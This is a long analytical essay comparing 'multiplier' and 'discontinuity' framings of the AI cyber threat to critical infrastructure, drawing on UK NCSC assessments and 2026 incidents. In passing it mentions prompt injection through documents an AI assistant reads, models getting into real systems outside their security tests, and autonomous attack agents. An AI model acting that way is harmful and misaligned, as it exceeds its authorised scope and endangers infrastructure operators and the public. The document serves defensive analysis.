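# Incremental and discontinuous framings of the AI threat to critical infrastructure

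## What the two framings claim

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as power, water, transport, health and finance. Criminals and hostile states have attacked the computers behind these systems for years. Computer Weekly reported that between January and May 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on computer security, managed 200 incidents affecting the country's critical infrastructure and its supporting ecosystem. Artificial intelligence (AI) now helps some attackers, and the people who prepare for such attacks disagree about how much it changes the threat.

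In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the NCSC judged that AI would make intrusions more frequent and more damaging by improving attackers' existing techniques, "rather than creating novel threat vectors". In March 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, urged governments to prepare for AI agents that could run whole campaigns against well-defended networks without a human operator.

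The NCSC's judgement is an example of the multiplier framing, which holds that AI makes existing kinds of attack faster, more numerous or more efficient but doesn't create new kinds. The think tank's advice is an example of the discontinuity framing, which holds that planners should expect a break in the scale or kind of attack, mainly from autonomous agents. Both terms are vaguer than they sound, because "discontinuous" covers at least three separate claims and "multiplier" is used without a figure for the size of the increase.

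### A water utility and its attackers

A regional water utility uses information technology (IT) for email, billing and customer records, as any office does. Its operational technology (OT) is the computers and controllers that start pumps, open valves and set the dose of chlorine. An IT failure loses the utility money and data, while an OT failure can leave a town without water or with unsafe water. OT is also harder to update because a controller may stay in service for decades and installing a fix can mean stopping the plant. The NCSC thinks attackers will likely use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in legacy technology at scale across national infrastructure, as the defence think tank RUSI noted in *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

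An intruder who wants to tamper with the chlorine must first choose a utility and study it, get into a machine on the office network, widen his access, find a way across to the control network and learn how that particular plant works. He can then change a setting and get the effect he wants. Security specialists call the whole sequence the attack chain. The stages matter here because AI may help a lot with one and hardly at all with another. For example, a better phishing email gets the intruder into the office network sooner but doesn't help him work out how the plant doses chlorine.

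Attackers often get in by exploiting a vulnerability, a flaw in software or in how it is set up. If the maker of the utility's remote-access gateway has published a fix, the flaw is a known vulnerability, and the danger lasts until the utility installs the fix. If no fix exists, the flaw is a zero-day, and the utility has to rely on other defences, such as noticing odd behaviour on its network or keeping the gateway off the public internet.

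AI can take part in an attack as a tool or as an agent. A chatbot that drafts a phishing email on request is a tool. An agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it act. It runs a command, reads the output, chooses the next step and repeats until it reaches the goal or gives up. Its autonomy depends on how much it can do between human decisions. It has little if the attacker approves every command, and much more if it can work overnight towards the goal from a single instruction such as "get into the control network".

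### Three claims inside "discontinuous"

The narrowest claim, which concerns only the technology, is that AI's ability to attack computers jumps. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies technological progress, measures a jump against the earlier trend, as the number of years of progress at the old rate that would have produced the same improvement. Its example is computer chess, which made a bit over five years' worth of progress at once in 2007. The group found jumps of more than about ten years' worth to be rare in any technology, and had verified around five such jumps. That count predates today's AI models, so it is only a starting presumption.

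On this measure, even very fast progress is continuous if it stays on its trend line. A RUSI guest commentary takes a similar view of one apparent leap, Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. It treats the model as one of a class that several developers were reaching, not as an isolated breakthrough. This may not reassure the utility. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's account of a debate about the pace of AI, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that progress can look gradual afterwards, to someone who knows which metric to plot, without having looked gradual at the time.

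A separate claim is that harm jumps, and this can happen while capability creeps. Suppose the utility needs thirty days to test and install any fix, and attackers need sixty days to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack. Better tools cut the sixty to fifty, then forty, then thirty-two. Nothing happens to the utility, because its fix always arrives first. At twenty-eight days every serious flaw in its gateway gives attackers a two-day opening. The tools improved no more in that last step than in the ones before. (The real interval had already shrunk to days by May 2025, according to the NCSC.)

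AI Impacts calls this the argument from payoff thresholds, and compares it to boats that improve steadily until one can suddenly reach the next island. The group doubts that such thresholds produce many jumps. When a large reward lies just past a threshold, people spend heavily to get there early, and the expense offsets much of the gain. In the utility's case, this would mean that attackers who stood to profit from beating the thirty-day mark could have done so before AI by hiring more programmers. The objection has some force for state services and rich criminal gangs, but less for attackers who could never have afforded the programmers.

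Because utilities' thresholds range from ten to ninety days, the threat may jump suddenly for one utility while rising gradually across the country. A sudden national jump would require many operators to have the same weak point, which could come from a shared supplier or a widely used controller.

The remaining claim is that AI brings a new kind of attack or attacker. Whether something counts as new depends on how finely it is described, since "someone breaks in and alters the dosing" would cover any future case, while a description that included the exact code would make new attacks a daily event. A more useful question for a planner is whether the defence has to change. Login codes protect the utility against stolen passwords whether a person or a program wrote the phishing email. But if the utility gives an AI assistant access to its control-room data, an attacker can hide instructions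 in a document that the assistant will read, and login codes do not prevent that. The NCSC counts such weaknesses in AI systems as an "additional threat vector", though in the same assessment it expects attackers' own use of AI to produce no novel ones.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for the company's GPT-6 Astra model, distinguishes harm by people who misuse the model from harm the model causes through its own unauthorised actions, with no malicious user involved. In the second case the attacker is new, with no motive that a government could deter in the usual way, but its methods can still be ordinary. In the summer of 2026, several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were testing their models' security skills when the models got into real systems outside the test. Most of the models used basic means such as reusing exposed credentials, according to Martin (2026),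 in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

OpenAI has built something close to the two framings into its own rules. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a "High" capability is one that significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, while a "Critical" one brings a meaningful risk of a "qualitatively new threat vector". A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

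- it can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human intervention; or
- it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

In September 2026 OpenAI declared Astra the first model to reach that level. Human teams also find zero-days, only fewer and more slowly, so a model can meet the zero-day condition by doing a familiar thing far better. Much of the evidence that OpenAI described was of this type, including working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The declaration therefore doesn't prove that a new kind of threat has arrived. The framework's test for a "net new" risk also includes outcomes that are new only in their scale, their cost or who can cause them, and many people would call AI a multiplier in those cases.

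So a person can hold any one of these claims without the others. The NCSC comes close to accepting a jump in capability while denying a new kind of attack. Its December 2026 post is titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, though a step change is a jump in AI Impacts' sense only if it exceeds the trend. A week earlier, the agency had reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks but said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Someone else might think that progress is smooth and attackers will stay human, but that the defences of a utility with thirty-day patching are about to fail abruptly. A third person might expect rogue agents but think they will be weak.

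### How large a multiplier?

The multiplier framing is clear about the kind of change AI will bring but vague about its size. In the chapter *The impact of AI on cyber threat* of its annual review for 2026, the NCSC expects AI to increase the "speed, scale and efficiency" of hostile actors. That description would fit either a doubling of attacks or a hundredfold increase.

Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, works out what the difference does to a target with several layers of defence. He begins with a point that headline figures for attack volume tend to hide. Worms and botnets already attack on a vast scale, but their attempts are copies of one another, so against a given target they usually all fail or all succeed. Volume becomes dangerous when each attempt is different, which is what AI might supply. For that case, let n be the number of layers,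 p the chance that any one layer fails against a given attempt, and N the number of independent attempts. The chance L that at least one attempt gets through every layer is

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

If the water utility has four layers of defense that each fail one time in ten, an attack gets through all four once in 10,000 attempts. At ten attempts a year, the yearly risk of a breach is about one in 1,000. If AI doubles the attempts, the risk rises to one in 500, and nobody at the utility would notice. If AI multiplies them by a hundred, the risk rises to nearly one in ten, and the utility should expect a breach within about a decade, even though only the number of attacks has changed.

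Under the formula, two more layers of the same quality bring the risk back to one in 1,000. Lohn's main result is that small, steady additions to the defences can offset exponential growth in the number of attempts. This works only if the layers fail independently, and in practice one stolen administrator password may open several of them. The layers also cost money and get in the way of people's work, and the utility needs them in place before the attempts multiply.

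The number of attempts may be the wrong concern for infrastructure. *Defense in Depth* (2019), which Lohn builds on, suggests that infrastructure operators may face few but highly skilled attackers, which means a low N and a high p in the formula. If the utility still faces ten attempts a year but AI raises the attackers' chance of beating each layer from 10% to 32%, the yearly risk is again about one in ten, as bad as after a hundredfold rise in attempts. Undoing that increase takes four more layers, eight in all, rather than the two that were enough before.

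Learning makes an even bigger difference. An attacker who starts afresh each time needs about 10,000 attempts, on average, to get through the utility's original four layers. By Lohn's formula, one who remembers how he beat each layer needs about 36. The utility's best hope is then to detect the attacker before he gets through. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected, he completes all 36 unseen about 16% of the time; at 10%, about 2% of the time. Skilled human intruders already learn in this way. An AI agent that patiently did the same against every utility in the country at once would, on paper, multiply a familiar threat, but the people responsible for those utilities might reasonably call it a discontinuity.

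### What would count as evidence

| Claim | Counts for it | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability jumps | New models beat the trend on an unchanged test by several years' worth of progress | Successive models land near the trend line, however steep it is |
| Harm jumps | Successful intrusions or service failures climb much faster than AI capability | Harm climbs in step with capability, or better defences absorb the increase |
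| A new kind of attack appears | An attack beats an operator that had followed current guidance, and stopping the next one takes a different defence | Investigators keep tracing intrusions to unpatched flaws, stolen passwords and exposed equipment |
| A new kind of attacker appears | An agent runs a campaign from choice of target to final effect without human direction | People still choose the targets and step in at the hard stages |
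| AI is only a small multiplier | Independent attempts per operator rise a few times over, and their success rate stays flat | Attempts rise a hundredfold, or each layer fails much more often |

It is easy to read too much into a first-ever event. AI Impacts excludes cases in which a measure goes from zero to one, because every new thing produces such a jump on some scale. The first break-in at a water utility by an agent acting entirely by itself will be such a case. It will prove that such an attacker exists, but it will be evidence of a break in scale only if an older measure, such as the number of utilities that lose service in a year, also departs from its trend.

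Test results are direct evidence of what a model can do, but only indirect evidence of whether anyone will use it against real infrastructure or whether operators would notice in time. For example, a model that takes over a practice copy of a water plant has shown what it can do under those test conditions.

Quiet periods are also weak evidence, and they quickly become outdated. In late September 2026 Martin reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates and that no comparable rise in attacks had followed. Two months later the NCSC described a marked rise since September. Even a long run of familiar intrusions is only slight evidence that new methods have not arrived, because an attacker who can get into a utility through an unpatched gateway has no reason to use a zero-day.

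## How government assessments describe the threat

The NCSC has published three formal assessments of how AI helps hackers, in January 2024, May 2025 and late 2026. During 2026 officials also used much stronger language in speeches and statements. The agency's judgements are hard to check because it relies partly on classified intelligence and publishes little of its evidence.

UK government intelligence analysts share a yardstick that gives words such as "unlikely" set meanings in formal assessments. "Unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25% to 35%, "realistic possibility" 40% to just under 50%, "likely" 55% to 75%, "highly likely" 80% to 90%, and "almost certain" 95% or more. "Unlikely" can therefore mean a chance of about one in three, though many readers will take it to mean that they can stop worrying. A water company told in May 2025 that it had a one-in-three chance of flooding by 2027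 would have started building flood defences.

### The assessments of 2024 and 2025

In January 2024, the NCSC judged in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the following two years. It expected the threat to come from the "evolution and enhancement" of attackers' existing tactics, techniques and procedures.

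The agency also assessed who would gain from AI and at which stage of an attack. It expected novices to gain the most in phishing and similar tricks, though from a low base. AI would help attackers already inside a network to copy data out, but for moving from machine to machine the agency expected only "minimal uplift" for states and organised criminals and none for novices. At a water utility, moving between machines is how an intruder gets from the billing system towards the pumps.

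In making these judgements, the assessors assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" during the period. Transformative AI here means advanced systems that change society, such as autonomous ones that learn to surpass people at most intellectual tasks. The assessors said the assumption needed to stay under review because a breakthrough could have significant implications for malware and zero-days. The 2024 assessment is therefore weak evidence against the discontinuity framing, since the assessors assumed that the main kind of discontinuity would not occur.

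They gave no odds on fully automated attacks either. The closest they came was saying that writing malware, finding flaws and moving through networks would "continue to rely on human expertise" in the near term.

In May 2025 the NCSC still expected AI to improve existing methods, but it dropped the assumption about breakthroughs and warned that "technical surprise is likely." On the yardstick, "likely" means the assessors thought it more probable than not that some development in AI and hacking would surprise them.

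They also judged the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" to be "unlikely to 2027", and said that skilled attackers would still need to be involved. They were almost certain that those attackers would keep trying to automate single stages, such as exploiting flaws or changing malware quickly to avoid detection.

The judgement on automation covers only advanced attacks that run from the first stage to the last without a person. If an agent tried factory-set passwords on a list of small utilities until one worked, and then switched off the pumps, the judgement would still hold, because nothing about the attack was advanced. It would also hold if a person stepped in once during a sophisticated campaign to get the agent past a difficult stage. Even a single attack that met every condition would not show that the assessors had reasoned badly, because events with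 a 30% chance happen quite often.

The warning about surprise is compatible with this judgement, since the surprise could come from elsewhere, such as a powerful model that anyone can download. But people who expect to be surprised have less reason to trust their own estimate of around 30%, which makes it more important for planners to consider what would happen if the true figure were higher.

In 2024 the agency had expected AI to help attackers most with social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people into giving access or information. By 2025 it thought the most significant development would highly likely come from finding flaws in software and building attacks on them. It also expected AI to help skilled attackers find zero-days if they could adapt a model or build their own. If defences lagged or stayed as they were, it saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become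 more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. Better attacks on software flaws matter more to infrastructure than better phishing, because a flaw in a widely used controller exposes every plant that uses it.

### From years to months

In June 2026 the leaders of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, issued a joint call to action, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They wrote that AI "is rapidly transforming cyber risk". They expected it to change both attack and defence fundamentally, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

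The statement committed American and Australian agencies, as well as British ones, to a much shorter timescale than the NCSC had used a year earlier. But as Martin noted in September, the nature of the "fundamental transformation" remained unclear. The phrase could mean that every criminal gang will be able to do what only a few states can do today, which would be a very large multiplier, or that agents will run campaigns without people, which would be closer to the discontinuity framing. It also doesn't correspond to any point on the yardstick.

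New Zealand's NCSC came closer to discussing autonomy in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, which described the newest models as excelling in "autonomous task execution". But the danger it described was a familiar one, that attackers would exploit newly found flaws "at a greater speed and scale than ever before".

British officials also differed on whether AI would favour attackers or defenders. On 21 September Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so AI-enabled attacks would probably grow while automated defences struggled to keep up, as Martin reported. Six weeks later, the agency wrote in its Annual Review that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own or operate the systems and can monitor and change them. It added that this advantage "is not a given"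 and would require direction and investment.

The word "remain" implies that defenders already have the advantage, so it is hard to reconcile the two by reading Chismon as describing the present and the review as describing what well-funded defenders could achieve. A utility with two IT staff and a plant that it can't easily shut down for updates may own its systems but be unable to do much to defend them.

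### Horne's remark and the forecasts to 2028

The NCSC published its Annual Review, *The State of the Cyber Nation*, on 3 November 2026. Launching it, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that organisations faced a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. He said this was because long-tolerated flaws could now be found and exploited "at a scale that was once unimaginable", and "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us".

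Horne's statement is the plainest official expression of the multiplier framing. It also suggests a far larger multiplier than the 2024 assessment did, although it gives no figure.

Horne's evidence came mainly from defenders. Major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. According to Martin, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Horne was therefore forecasting harm from capability, which is less certain than forecasting it from a trend in actual attacks. This is still reasonable for a warning agency, because if it waited for the harm, its warning would come too late.

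The agency's incident counts did not show a surge either. It rated 80 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*. The previous review had counted 204, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber 'Perfect Storm'*. The difference may not reflect a real fall, because Horne had described the number as "fairly steady" earlier in the year, and the agency may have changed how it classifies incidents. In 2024 the NCSC had written that a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively. By that test, their effective use of AI was still unproven in early November. The marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that the agency reported later that month was the first official sign that the forecast might be coming true.

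Horne was also trying to persuade company boards to spend money. In *Cyber chief*, its press release for the review, the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed to AI. Executives are responsible for old weaknesses they left in place, but they could plead bad luck if AI had invented a new kind of attack. Horne's remark could still be true, and it agrees with what the agency's assessors had written in 2024 and 2025. But a speech meant to change behaviour is weaker evidence than a formal assessment with stated probabilities.

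According to AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026), the NCSC thinks AI is more likely to enhance and scale existing techniques than to find brand new vulnerabilities. But the same article describes two critical flaws that AI helped discover in a programming language that 70% of the world's websites depend on. The NCSC's claim makes more sense as a prediction that attackers will mostly use AI on familiar weaknesses. A newly discovered flaw is also not a new kind of attack, since an intruder who exploits one in a utility's remote-access gateway is still breaking in through the gateway.

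The remark also leaves out attacks on AI itself. According to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (2026), the agency warned in the review that the use of AI inside critical infrastructure had given adversaries more to attack. The agency had given a similar warning in 2025.

The successor to the 2025 assessment is the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028. The agency has publicised several judgements with that horizon:

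- It is highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the UK's critical infrastructure by 2028, as Martin reported.
- It is highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by then, according to Constantin. The agency thinks China is the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure, and that it highly likely has the intent.
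- The forecast of AI-enabled attacks at scale on legacy technology, which RUSI reported from a lecture by Horne, carries only a "likely".

The ransomware judgement has the higher probability and attracted the headlines, but a single attack would fulfil it. Whether an attack counts depends on what "AI-powered" means. The agency had said in 2024 that ransomware gangs were already using AI to help with coding, so under a loose definition very little would have to change for the forecast to come true. The judgement about legacy technology is less confident but more worrying, because "at scale" implies that many operators would be affected at the same time.

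These judgements cover who will use AI and against which targets. They include no estimate of how likely an AI is to carry out an advanced attack alone, so they don't update the 2025 judgement that this was "unlikely". A planner also can't simply extend that judgement to 2028, because it covered a shorter period and assessors made it before the 2026 models existed. Even without new evidence, an event that is unlikely in one period can easily be likely in a longer one, because it has more time to happen.

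### The post of 1 December

On 1 December 2026 the NCSC published the post on a "major step change" in AI's offensive ability. Its author, Peter Haigh, wrote that the "unrelenting progress" of the most advanced models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". He wrote it because two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built, a result the agency called "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

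Of the two descriptions of progress, "unrelenting" suggests a steady climb and "step change" suggests a jump. The distinction may not matter much to an operator, which has to act in either case if its defences were adequate for last year's models but aren't for this year's. It does matter for forecasting, because operators might get some time to catch up after an isolated jump, whereas steady progress at this rate would soon bring another advance of the same size.

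The post also shows that the agency has changed what it treats as grounds for a public warning. Haigh was responding to what AI models had done in a test, before anyone had done the same to a real operator.

| Document | Date | Horizon | Judgement on novelty | Judgement on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC assessment | January 2024 | 2025 | Existing techniques evolve, assuming no AI breakthrough | No odds on full automation; difficult stages still rely on human expertise |
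| NCSC assessment | May 2025 | 2027 | Existing techniques improve, with no novel threat vectors; technical surprise likely | Fully automated advanced attacks unlikely; skilled people stay in the loop |
| Five Eyes statement | June 2026 | Months | "Fundamental transformation", of an unclear kind | None in Martin's reports |
| NCSC Annual Review | November 2026 | 2028 | AI scales up the exploitation of old weaknesses | None in Martin's or AsiaOne's reports |
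| NCSC post | December 2026 | Present | A step change in capability | Responds to AI models' success in a hacking test |

### A larger multiplier or a different framing?

Officials' views on whether AI will produce new methods of attack have hardly changed. In 2024 they expected existing techniques to evolve, in 2025 they expected no novel threat vectors, and in November 2026 Horne said that AI had not invented new ways to attack. Over the same period they became much more alarmed about speed and scale, and their forecast changed from more attacks over two years to an unprecedented rise within months.

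The assessments did more than describe AI as a larger threat multiplier. In its December post, the NCSC accepted that AI's capability had jumped, at least in its own loose sense of the term. Horne's "unprecedented rise" is a forecast of a break in the scale of attacks, which is one meaning of discontinuity. A think tank that wants governments to plan for a sudden change in the volume of attacks would mostly agree with his speech. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who or what carries out the attacks.

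Official language about attackers' goals is still conservative. In the Annual Review's chapter on AI, the NCSC judged that the technology is "unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors". That judgement makes sense if the actors are the criminals and governments the agency already follows, using AI as a tool. It applies much less well to an agent that pursues a goal nobody intended, or one that keeps going after its operator has lost control of it. When assessors insisted in 2025 that skilled people would stay in the loop, they assumed the same kind of attacker.

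The strongest language has also come from the least formal documents. Officials used "real prospect", "once unimaginable" and "not years, it is months" in a speech and in a statement that urged leaders to act, and these phrases have no agreed probabilities. Constantin quotes the agency's more familiar wording in the Annual Review, that AI is "almost certain" to act as a force multiplier.

The government's spending suggests that it takes the speed of attacks seriously. It has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of AI agents that will detect and block attacks, according to Martin. Horne described it as "machine speed cyber defence at a national scale". Such a network would be equally useful against human attackers who use AI to move faster and against an AI agent working alone, so the government can fund it without deciding which it expects.

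## Why assessors treat AI as speeding up familiar attacks

Put as an argument, the multiplier framing has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Attackers keep their goals. Criminals still want money, and hostile states still want secrets or the power to disrupt.
2. Attackers mostly get in through old weaknesses, such as unpatched software, weak passwords and equipment that anyone can reach from the internet.
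3. AI helps with separate stages of the attack chain, and people still have to join the stages together.
4. Therefore the defences that work against today's attackers will go on working.

The premise about goals concerns attackers, and the one about stages concerns technology. The premise about old weaknesses concerns both attackers' habits and how poorly many operators maintain their systems. The conclusion about defence doesn't strictly follow from these premises, because an attack that is familiar in every detail can still succeed if it is over before anyone responds. To reach that conclusion, an assessor also has to assume that defenders will have enough time to respond.

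### Goals and ways in

An intrusion at the water utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, counts against the premise about goals. According to *AI in the Breach*, an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, the intruder broke into the utility's office network in January 2026 with no apparent interest in operational technology, and told Anthropic's Claude model to survey the network. Claude picked out a server that linked the office to the control systems, rated it an important target and looked for ways in. It then tried a long list of default and utility-specific passwords on the server's login page. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder got any further.

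The premise holds for attackers in general, since many of them wanted to sabotage water supplies before AI could help. It is less reassuring for a single utility, whose managers could once hope that data thieves in the office network would miss the route to the pumps or fail to recognize it. In Monterrey, Claude identified such a route within hours.

The premise about old weaknesses has more support. Matthews's *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (2026) quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, as saying in November 2026 that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale. That summer, attackers hit the water systems of dozens of small American towns. Most of the systems had controllers connected directly to the internet with factory-set or weak passwords, according to CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报*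 (2026), a Chinese trade-press report. US agencies described similar weaknesses in the FBI's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint advisory on a common family of programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small computers that run pumps and valves.

This premise is weak because it groups very different cases together as "old". Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, told reporters that the water attackers had used flaws known for years. He said nobody had fixed them because they were minor and hard to exploit. That was sensible at the time, since a utility that can fix ten flaws a month should start with the easiest to exploit. But if AI makes the harder ones easy to exploit, the utility has its priorities in the wrong order and a long backlog it never planned to clear.

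Flaws can also become serious in combination. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) describes "Copy Fail", a Linux flaw that lets someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it. An attacker can't use Copy Fail alone to break in from outside, but it can turn a minor breach, such as one stolen password, into the loss of a server. Koch, an independent researcher, therefore wants organisations to rank flaws by how well they combine with others, as well as by severity.

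At the other extreme, a weakness may have been known for only an hour. Google's researchers found a criminal system called exploit_agent that examines software updates, works out which flaw each one fixes and builds an attack on computers that don't have the update yet. Its victims are attacked through known, fixable flaws, so the case supports the premise. But advice to install updates is poor protection for a utility that needs thirty days to test each one.

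### Single stages or whole attacks

In May 2025 the NCSC expected attackers to automate single stages of an attack, with skilled people still involved. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reached a similar view in *SoK* (2026), a review of 226 sources on advanced AI and critical infrastructure. They found that several AI agents working together might automate parts of an attack chain. The evidence was strongest for attacks in which AI assists a person or works partly on its own, and weaker for agents that compromise infrastructure independently. Their literature search ended in January 2026.

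Ten months later Google announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". Its main example was exploit_agent, which could try out its attacks without a hacker directing each step. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reported the case. So by the end of 2026 the premise about separate stages was no longer true of every attack.

The incremental framing still fitted attacks on critical infrastructure. The operator of exploit_agent seemed mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, and Google didn't disclose how many break-ins had succeeded. An attack on a website is also short, because an attacker who has taken the data doesn't then need to learn how a plant works.

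### From the office network to the pumps

An intruder in a utility's office network is still a long way from controlling its pumps. Thapa and colleagues found that some AI-assisted techniques from office IT may carry over to systems that use industrial protocols, the standard languages in which controllers exchange readings and commands. An effective attack still depends on four kinds of knowledge, which AI can make easier to acquire but doesn't make unnecessary. For a water utility, they would look roughly like this:

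| Knowledge | What the intruder must work out | Where it can be found |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | How to send a command that the controller will accept | Published standards and makers' manuals |
| Process | How dose, flow and storage time affect the water that reaches customers | Textbooks, for the general principles |
| Site | Which setting on which controller belongs to the chlorine pump | Drawings and files on the utility's own network |
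| Safety | Which alarms, limits and manual checks would stop a dangerous change | Partly in the same files, partly in the habits of the staff |

Sending a command to industrial equipment has been easy for years, but an attacker also needs to know which commands will do damage. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes two cases from 2026 that illustrate this. In one, an intruder forced open certain valves in an Israeli food producer's refrigeration system. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded and destroyed the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The commands were simple, but the intruder had to know which valves to open and that the compressors wouldn't survive the flooding.

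The other case was ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. Its developers had finished the part that spreads by USB stick, but had no working version of the part meant to change a plant's settings. A mistake in its targeting check also made it delete itself. Kaspersky, the security company whose researchers collected both cases, called many modern attempts on industrial systems "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

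How much an attacker needs to know depends on the effect he wants. The intruder at the food producer also changed the password on the central controller and locked the operators out, which requires no knowledge of refrigeration engineering. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that attackers altered the water pressure in some of the American towns, and that officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. The knowledge barrier probably protects a town much better against a precisely altered chlorine dose than against a few days of unreliable water. Assessors who cite the barrier as reassurance should specify which kind of attack they mean.

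### Industrial knowledge on demand

Hultquist supports the premise about old weaknesses but is much less confident that a lack of industrial knowledge will keep holding attackers back. According to CBINEWS, he argued that obscurity used to protect industrial control systems because only a few specialists understood them, and attackers usually didn't. Now, he argued, an attacker can have an AI agent learn the system and carry out the attack. He expects groups a tier below the leading states to gain abilities that only those states had before.

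Others who work on these systems agree at least that AI is making attacks easier. Markus Mueller of the industrial security firm Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers once had to get hold of a controller or study its technical manuals before they could target it. The US agencies wrote in their August advisory that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write working attack scripts for industrial controllers. Security specialists also told Alspach (2026), for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, that the expertise and effort required had often discouraged hackers and that AI was lowering this barrier.

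An earlier report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, made the opposite forecast. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* predicted that using machine learning to model an industrial process would reduce failed attacks by advanced groups but would not help weaker ones. That was reasonable for a model that an attacker has to build from a plant's own data, which only a capable group could collect. A general-purpose model has already been trained on the manuals and textbooks, so its user does not need that skill.

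The Monterrey intrusion is the closest thing to a real-world test of the dispute, and both sides can cite it. Claude recognised the gateway and explained why it mattered, but it didn't tell the intruder how to manipulate the equipment behind it. That knowledge is what set the food producer's attacker apart from ZionSiphon's developers. Help Net Security therefore goes too far in concluding that Claude supplied the knowledge whose scarcity had kept such attacks rare. Dragos concluded that current models bring no new capabilities specific to industrial systems, though they make those systems more visible to intruders.

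The table above suggests how to settle part of the disagreement. Hultquist is surely right about protocols and general process engineering, because AI models are good at explaining what is already public. Thapa and colleagues are right that training can't tell a model which setting controls the chlorine pump at a particular waterworks. But an intruder in the office network may find such details in the utility's files, and an AI agent can read thousands of pages overnight. Staff may also disclose some of them. Kaspersky's researchers think industrial firms are already putting their engineering problems to public AI models, and that attackers will eventually benefit from the information that accumulates there.

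An agent may also be able to learn a site by exploring it. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by the AI security lab Irregular, treats the step to industrial sabotage as largely a change of tools, in which the agent gets access to a controller instead of office software. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports an October 2026 laboratory test in which AI models met every objective on industrial systems that were new to them. A laboratory has no shift workers to notice that a pump sounds wrong, but the result makes it harder to argue that attackers need years in the industry to acquire site knowledge.

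### Attack compression

Koch calls AI's effect on an attack "attack compression", which he defines as a reduction in the time, skill, cost or coordination an attacker needs to complete one or more steps of an intrusion. AI can compress an attack without inventing anything, so the idea fits the multiplier framing well.

In Monterrey, Claude wrote a 17,000-line program for use inside the network. The program used only publicly known techniques, and Claude kept improving it as the intruder reported what had failed. Claude also helped turn a basic tool for controlling hacked machines into a professional one in two days. Dragos estimated that AI had cut tool-building from days or weeks to hours.

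The time AI saves on one stage of an attack can hide how close the attacker is to saving much more. Suppose an intruder needs 20 days to take over a utility's office network and 60 days to learn how the plant works. If AI cuts the 20 days to one, the whole attack takes 61 days instead of 80, about a quarter less. If AI later cuts the 60 days to two, the attack takes three days. Even if the tools improve steadily, most of the time is saved when they speed up the slowest stage. For attacks with physical effects, acquiring industrial knowledge has been the slowest stage, so how much AI shortens these attacks depends heavily on whether Hultquist is right about that stage.

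AI can speed up attacks so much that the change is no longer incremental well before it is fully autonomous, while people still direct every attack. Some people place that threshold at full autonomy. *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argues that an AI able to attack critical infrastructure from start to finish could amount to a new superweapon.

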